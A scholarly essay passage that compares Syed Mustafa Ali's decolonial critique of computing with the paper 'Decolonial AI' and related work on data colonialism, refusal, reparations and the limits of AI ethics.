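Some work resembles Ali's more closely than anything in AI ethics does, yet shows no visible influence from him. *Decoloniality, Digital-coloniality and Computer Programming Education* (Geyser, 2024) lists 161 works, but nothing by Ali and not "Decolonial AI". Hanli Geyser teaches programming and digital art theory in Johannesburg, and found that students who could discuss colonialism in the theory class still thought of code as neutral. Like Ali, she wants to criticise computing from the inside. She thinks most decolonial teaching avoids this by changing the examples or the language of instruction but not programming itself. She also begins from her own position, as a white South African who is "inextricably complicit in coloniality".

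Geyser is more specific than Ali about where values enter a program. Function length and variable names make no difference to the computer, so the rules about them exist for other people. Programmers also decide what the system should treat as valid input and which kind of performance to measure. Many small decisions like these can add up to a facial recognition system that fails on some faces, even though nobody intended it. She proposes that students discuss these choices as they learn to read and write code.

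This partly fills the gap in Ali's argument, where he needed to show how colonial ways of knowing survive inside particular technologies. Geyser shows that programming follows social conventions, but every craft does, and a rule about variable names could be social without being colonial. To support the stronger point that these conventions are colonial, she quotes another scholar's claim that Western logic lies at the core of the digital computer, which is again an argument from origins.

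Geyser could easily have come across Ali, because she cites the article in which Couldry and Mejias describe his work in two sentences. She may have read those sentences and had no use for them. Her theory comes from Quijano, Mignolo and Grosfoguel, so she could have reached a position near his by starting from the same books.

A citation of Charles Mills in a paper on AI is also unreliable evidence of Ali's influence, although Mills seemed to be Ali's most distinctive source. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, argues that decolonising AI means abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that it creates or strengthens. "Disenclosure" is Mbembe's word. Mollema uses Mills to argue that whiteness, understood as a category of being rather than a skin colour, came to define who counts as human in Western societies. This is very close to the idea behind Ali's "de-raced"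 body, but Mollema cites Mills's 1998 book for it and takes the rest of the account of race from Mbembe and Frantz Fanon.

### What the reference lists miss

The most likely reason for Ali's absence from AI ethics is that his 2016 essay is six pages in a student magazine and barely mentions AI. "Decolonial AI" is a full article on the subject in a philosophy journal, the same one in which Muldoon and Wu published. A researcher who needs one reference on AI and colonialism will naturally choose "Decolonial AI". Where a work appeared can't be the whole explanation, though, since Geyser published with the Association for Computing Machinery, which also publishes the student magazine.

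The reference lists of Couldry and Mejias, Adams, Muldoon and Wu, and Geyser all omit Ali's later essays on existential risk (2019) and transhumanism (2020). These essays should have suited AI researchers better than his earlier work, since both connect ideas about AI's future with whiteness. The omission is most noticeable in Muldoon and Wu, whose discussion of how people imagine intelligent machines as white relies on a 2020 article by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal.

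A handful of articles from 2021 to 2024 cannot show how often AI researchers cite Ali overall, and citations are an imperfect sign of influence. Couldry and Mejias cite him but would have written much the same article without him, and other researchers could have learned from him in a seminar without ever citing him. Ali took part in a University of Cambridge project on the histories of AI and co-wrote an article from it in 2023, which shows that other scholars in the field wanted to work with him. However, the article is weak evidence of his influence on later authors, because he is one of its authors and people outside the group cannot tell which of its ideas were his.

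Editors have also invited Ali to contribute chapters. He lists a seven-page chapter in Portuguese, "Descolonizar a computação", in a 2021 book on digital labour that Rafael Grohmann edited for a São Paulo publisher. His long chapter on internet governance was published in São Paulo in 2018, in a collection on the Global South. Brazilian readers could therefore read his argument in Portuguese within a year of "Decolonial AI". Given the 2021 book's focus on work, the chapter might also have been useful for the article by Muldoon and Wu.

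## Ali's own judgement of efforts to decolonise AI

Ali does not seem to have said in print what he thinks of "Decolonial AI". He does not mention Mohamed, Png or Isaac in his 2021 article or in the text or references of his later talk, and he names no other authors in the abstract of his 2024 chapter on AI ethics. He has probably heard of the paper, because he has reviewed articles for *Philosophy & Technology*, the journal that published it, according to his Open University staff profile, *Dr (Syed) Mustafa Ali*. The profile does not specify which articles he reviewed or when.

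We have to infer Ali's judgement of the paper from what he has said about similar work. It would probably be unfavourable, although he agrees with the paper on more than his tone suggests.

### Colonisation as a metaphor

In May 2018 Ali gave a paper called "Decolonizing 'Datafication' Discourse" at a conference on data justice in Cardiff. In it he challenged academic critics of datafication, the conversion of more and more of human life into digital data. Ali summarised the paper three years later as arguing that these critics use the European colonisation of other peoples, which happened in particular places at particular times, as a metaphor. He thinks this puts the concerns of the Global North back at the centre while describing them in terms of violence that the North inflicted on the South.

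If a fitness app sells the heart rate of a user in Manchester to an insurer, that user has a real grievance, and "colonised" conveys how serious it feels. But nobody has taken their land or enslaved their family. If such cases become the typical example of colonialism, the people who did suffer those things end up as a source of vivid comparisons. Ali goes further and calls the metaphor itself an act of "(neo-)colonial violence", which rather weakens his point, because it stretches a word for conquest to cover an academic's choice of words.

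The criticism bears on "Decolonial AI" because the paper builds its idea of algorithmic coloniality on data colonialism. Some of its language is plainly analogy, as when it looks for "analogues" of colonial territory in the digital age, or describes "digital territories" that can become sites of extraction "like physical spaces". Its cases are harder to dismiss, because most of them concern people whose communities lived through colonial rule or slavery, such as Māori families, African Americans and Kenyan voters, rather than the North's own worries. Ali's objection fits best where the paper counts consumers in general as a periphery, since that would include the person in Manchester.

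Ali does not say in his summary which critics he had in mind. Couldry and Mejias report that a 2016 article by Thatcher and two colleagues introduced the term "data colonialism" and offered it only as a metaphor. In their own version, which they first presented in 2017 and published from 2018, they insist that colonial extraction is "a real, not metaphorical, feature" of capitalism. On the weaker of their two readings, old colonial relations still affect how technology companies expand, as with Facebook's Free Basics internet programme in Africa. On the stronger, taking data is a new seizure of resources, on a par with the seizure of land that began colonialism.

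Other scholars had objected that digital platforms lack the physical brutality of colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonisers always used many methods, including law and science. They define colonialism by its vision of a few people as entitled to the world's resources. This definition answers the objection but makes the concept very broad, and they accept that the new colonialism can happen "potentially anywhere". They have good reason to include the North, because their account would otherwise leave out poor Americans harmed by automated welfare systems. They also say that the consequences are worst where the new colonialism overlaps with the old.

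Part of this dispute is factual, such as whether Free Basics depended on advantages that empire had left behind. But Ali and his opponents could agree on the facts and still disagree about Manchester, because they want to use the word "colonialism" for different purposes. Couldry and Mejias want a common reference point for resistance everywhere, whereas Ali wants to keep attention on the people Europe colonised.

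Densua Mumford, a scholar of international relations at Leiden University, made a separate criticism of data colonialism in 2022 and did not cite Ali. Mumford finds the concept's account of extraction convincing but doubts that it is very decolonial. For Mumford, decolonial theory is mainly about knowledge, and about how Europe used the belief that it saw the world objectively to justify destroying other ways of knowing and living. Data colonialism treats knowledge as secondary to the taking of resources, so a liberal could accept the whole thesis and propose a better privacy law in response.

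Mumford wondered why the concept was not called "data coloniality". "Decolonial AI" had already chosen "coloniality" for its own term in 2020, and it describes AI researchers' ability to decide what counts as valid knowledge in a dataset as a form of power. Most of Mumford's criticism therefore does not apply to it, even where Ali's still does.

Ali himself later became less strict. In the undated talk, he lists data colonialism among several ways of understanding datafication, without objecting that the term is a metaphor. He says that computing now generates "new forms of colonialism (digitalised, datafied, algorithmic)", and adds his own phrase, "bits in the ground", for networked sensors that replace boots on the ground. By the standard he set in 2018, this also looks like a metaphor. The word "algorithmic" recalls "Decolonial AI", but nothing in the talk suggests he took it from there.

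Ali ends the same talk with Tuck and Yang's warning that decolonisation is not a metaphor, which Mohamed had quoted in his 2018 blog post. Ali has just called for a redistribution of wealth and land, and he quotes the warning to guard against "the politics of performance". Mohamed drew the opposite lesson from it, that the word should be used sparingly. He thought "decolonisation" would lose its meaning if it stood for every kind of social justice, and that people often used it merely to signal an enemy. He wanted plainer language about what needed to change.

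Tuck and Yang argue that decolonisation requires the return of land, and they warn against using the word as a metaphor. Neither Mohamed nor Ali fully follows this warning. Mohamed's co-written paper "Decolonial AI" leaves land aside. Ali does include land, but changing an algorithm or a syllabus doesn't return any, so "decolonising computing" is largely a metaphor by Tuck and Yang's definition, even when Ali uses the phrase.

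Their remedies differ as well. Mohamed's post recommends open-source software, open data and more open publishing, partly because he feared that poorer countries would come to depend on AI from China or the United States. Sharing tools and data is a sensible response to dependence, but it does much less to address Ali's objection to the spread of datafication itself.

### The core and the question of refusal

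By October 2020, Ali was asking whether some systems should exist at all. In his Black History Month talk, he discussed the 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of Solving "Bias" in Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that the story that AI is biased supports the story that it is inevitable. When a company admits that its system is biased, it makes "a strategic concession". The debate then moves to repairing the system, and people stop asking whether they want it. Ali calls the neglected option of rejecting the system "refusal".

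In the 2021 article Ali applies the same doubt to decolonial work. He questions whether computing should be central, even in "decolonial forms", and complains that decolonial scholars have not examined computerisation closely enough. This counts against the second duty in his own 2016 essay, because that duty presupposes a system to design.

"Decolonial AI" is open to the same criticism. It begins and ends with the prediction that the coming years "will usher in a wave of new scientific breakthroughs" driven by AI, and concludes that researchers must take more responsibility. The prediction has held up well, but it leaves little room for asking whether people should welcome these breakthroughs.

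"Decolonial AI" has a reasonable defence. If AI is coming anyway, somebody who can change it may do more good than somebody who refuses to take part. Two of the paper's three authors worked at DeepMind, and they hope that decolonial theory will help practitioners, "including ourselves", to ask critical questions. Ali's 2021 article calls for "taking the war to the core", and DeepMind is very close to that core. However, the paper carries a disclaimer that its opinions are personal and do not necessarily reflect the positions of the authors' organisations. Employees can raise questions about ownership or deployment, but their employer does not have to answer them.

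One of the paper's examples is an AI system that scored online comments for toxicity. The people it affected exposed its limitations, and later releases documented improvements. Mohamed and colleagues see this as a "simple and powerful" case of the centre learning from the periphery. On Ali's principles, it could equally be a case of people at the periphery doing quality control on a product they had never asked for. We could find out whether they had wanted the system by asking them, but neither side has tried to.

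"Decolonial AI" also argues that AI can serve resistance. It points to communities that built their own technologies to get around states and corporations, and expresses the hope that AI systems adapted to local conditions in original ways could become "creole technologies", useful in places and for purposes that their designers never imagined. Ali does not deny that this can happen, but he worries that such projects draw effort away from the core.

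The two sides disagree on a factual question, which is where the core is. "Decolonial AI" warns about simple oppositions and offers a method for exposing them, which Edward Said called contrapuntal analysis. Ali's plan to attack the core requires knowing fairly clearly what belongs to it. Yet in the 2020 talk Ali says that China and India are becoming entangled in the core, and Couldry and Mejias treat China and the West as the two poles of data colonialism. If China belongs to the core of AI, a theory that puts the core in the Global North and links its power to whiteness needs revising. The caution about simple oppositions in "Decolonial AI" seems wise here.

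### Pessimism, reparations and less computing

In 2020 Ali described his attitude to whether computing can be decolonised as "possibly agnosticism". In the undated talk, he speaks of his "increasing pessimism" about the prospects. The talk cites work from 2021, so it dates from then or later. His Open University profile lists a keynote with the same title as the talk at Blackathon, an online hackathon, in 2021, and another there in 2022 called "Can Computing be Decolonised?"

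Ali does not explain what made him more pessimistic. He says that computing has become a primary means, perhaps the main one, by which the colonial project continues after the end of formal empire. He does not compare computing with debt, trade rules, border controls and armies, as he would need to do to support such a large factual claim.

Ali's view of diversity is closer to that of "Decolonial AI" than one might expect. He calls work on equity, diversity and inclusion "necessary yet insufficient", because it does not address how power and resources flow between parts of the world. Mohamed and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the usual case for diversity, that it is good for business or a moral duty. They want it to become a "critical practice" that confronts power and cultural colonialism, and they expect it to change how teams think "at a fundamental level". This might well produce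 better decisions, but it would not necessarily change who owns a company or which countries receive its profits.

Ali demands reparations and the redistribution of wealth, land and infrastructure, and he wonders whether anyone can be committed to decolonisation without opposing capitalism. "Decolonial AI" asks for nothing comparable, so its aims differ from his on this point. Couldry and Mejias come closer to Ali. They helped to create the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which proposes boycotting extractive technologies and taxing big technology companies to repair the damage they have done. But such a tax would charge each company only for the harm it caused, whereas reparations for colonialism would also fall on those who inherited its gains.

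Ali's last demand is for degrowth, a deliberate reduction in production and consumption. In computing he takes this to mean "a qualified de-computerisation", along with less digitalisation and datafication. He mentions the human and ecological harm computing does, which falls more heavily on some people than on others, but does not say how de-computerisation would be qualified. Redistributing infrastructure would presumably give poorer countries more computers, while de-computerisation would mean fewer. The two demands are compatible if the North cuts back while the South expands, but he does not say so. Nor does he explain who would choose which systems to switch off, which matters because losing a hospital's records would be very different from losing an advertising network.

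The talk is less gloomy than its demands suggest, because Ali was addressing people who teach computing. He says that colonial logic can be built into standards, algorithms and working practices, and that students are most likely to be able to change these in their careers. "Decolonial AI" makes much the same case for reform from within. Since 2025 Ali has acted on this case by co-writing the first part of an Open University module on the ethics of AI. He and Mohamed both seem to think that practitioners can change something, but they disagree about how much such changes can achieve while ownership stays as it is, a difference that better evidence could narrow.

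### Regional dialects

Ali's most direct criticism of AI ethics is *The (Un)bearable Whiteness of AI Ethics* (Ali, Paragi and colleagues, 2024), a chapter he wrote with eight others for a handbook edited by David Gunkel and published in July 2024. The chapter argues that powerful groups have used AI ethics to maintain and extend their power by replacing the questions of "whether or not" to build a system, and for whose benefit, with the question of "how". Discussing how to build the system well then hides the fact that somebody has already decided to build it.

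How much this matters depends on the system. In the 2020 talk Ali mentions a BBC investigation of the British government's online checker for passport photographs. The checker flagged pictures of women with darker skin as failing the rules more than twice as often as pictures of men with lighter skin. People need passports, so asking how to make the checker work for everyone seems right. With software that tells the police which neighbourhoods to patrol, asking only how to make it fairer could leave out whether the police should use it at all. Researchers could study whether AI ethics usually hides the question of whether a system should be used, for instance by counting how often an ethics review ends with a company abandoning a product.

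Ali and colleagues then suggest, "respectfully", that alternatives to mainstream AI ethics, including "pluriversal" ones, may be little more than "regional dialects" of a global language that the powerful have established. Ali had adopted pluriversality from Mignolo in his early work, so he presumably doubts this use of the idea rather than the idea itself. The suggestion also makes his 2016 warning about co-option more specific.

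"Decolonial AI" is the sort of work they have in mind, whether or not they had read it. The 2020 paper recommends pluriversal ethics and lists Ubuntu, an African philosophy of community, among its resources. A company could rewrite the ethics policy for its facial recognition system in terms of Ubuntu and still release the system on the date it had always planned, having changed only the policy's language. The change would be much more substantial if a community reasoning from Ubuntu decided that nobody should use the system and could enforce its decision.

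"Decolonial AI" does fairly well by that test. It calls for communities to have the means to "contest, redress and reverse" what technology does to them, which goes beyond asking how to build it. But people can reverse a technology's effects only after they have happened, when they may already depend on the technology. The paper does not propose a right to refuse a system in advance, though such a right would be compatible with everything else in it.

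The accusation is also very hard to disprove. Almost any alternative that AI developers could understand would share some of their language and so might count as a dialect, as might a chapter in a handbook on AI ethics. The metaphor is more useful as a warning than as a finding unless Ali and his co-authors can describe a different language.

Ali's next contribution is a chapter in *Internet Decolonized* (Butt and Franklin, 2026), a collection on the internet and its governance that Oxford University Press plans to publish on 16 December 2026. Several chapters cover alternatives to the present internet, including community networks and a digital Pan-Africanism. Ali's chapter has the same title as the book, but with a question mark, and the subtitle "A Methodologically Dystopian Perspective".
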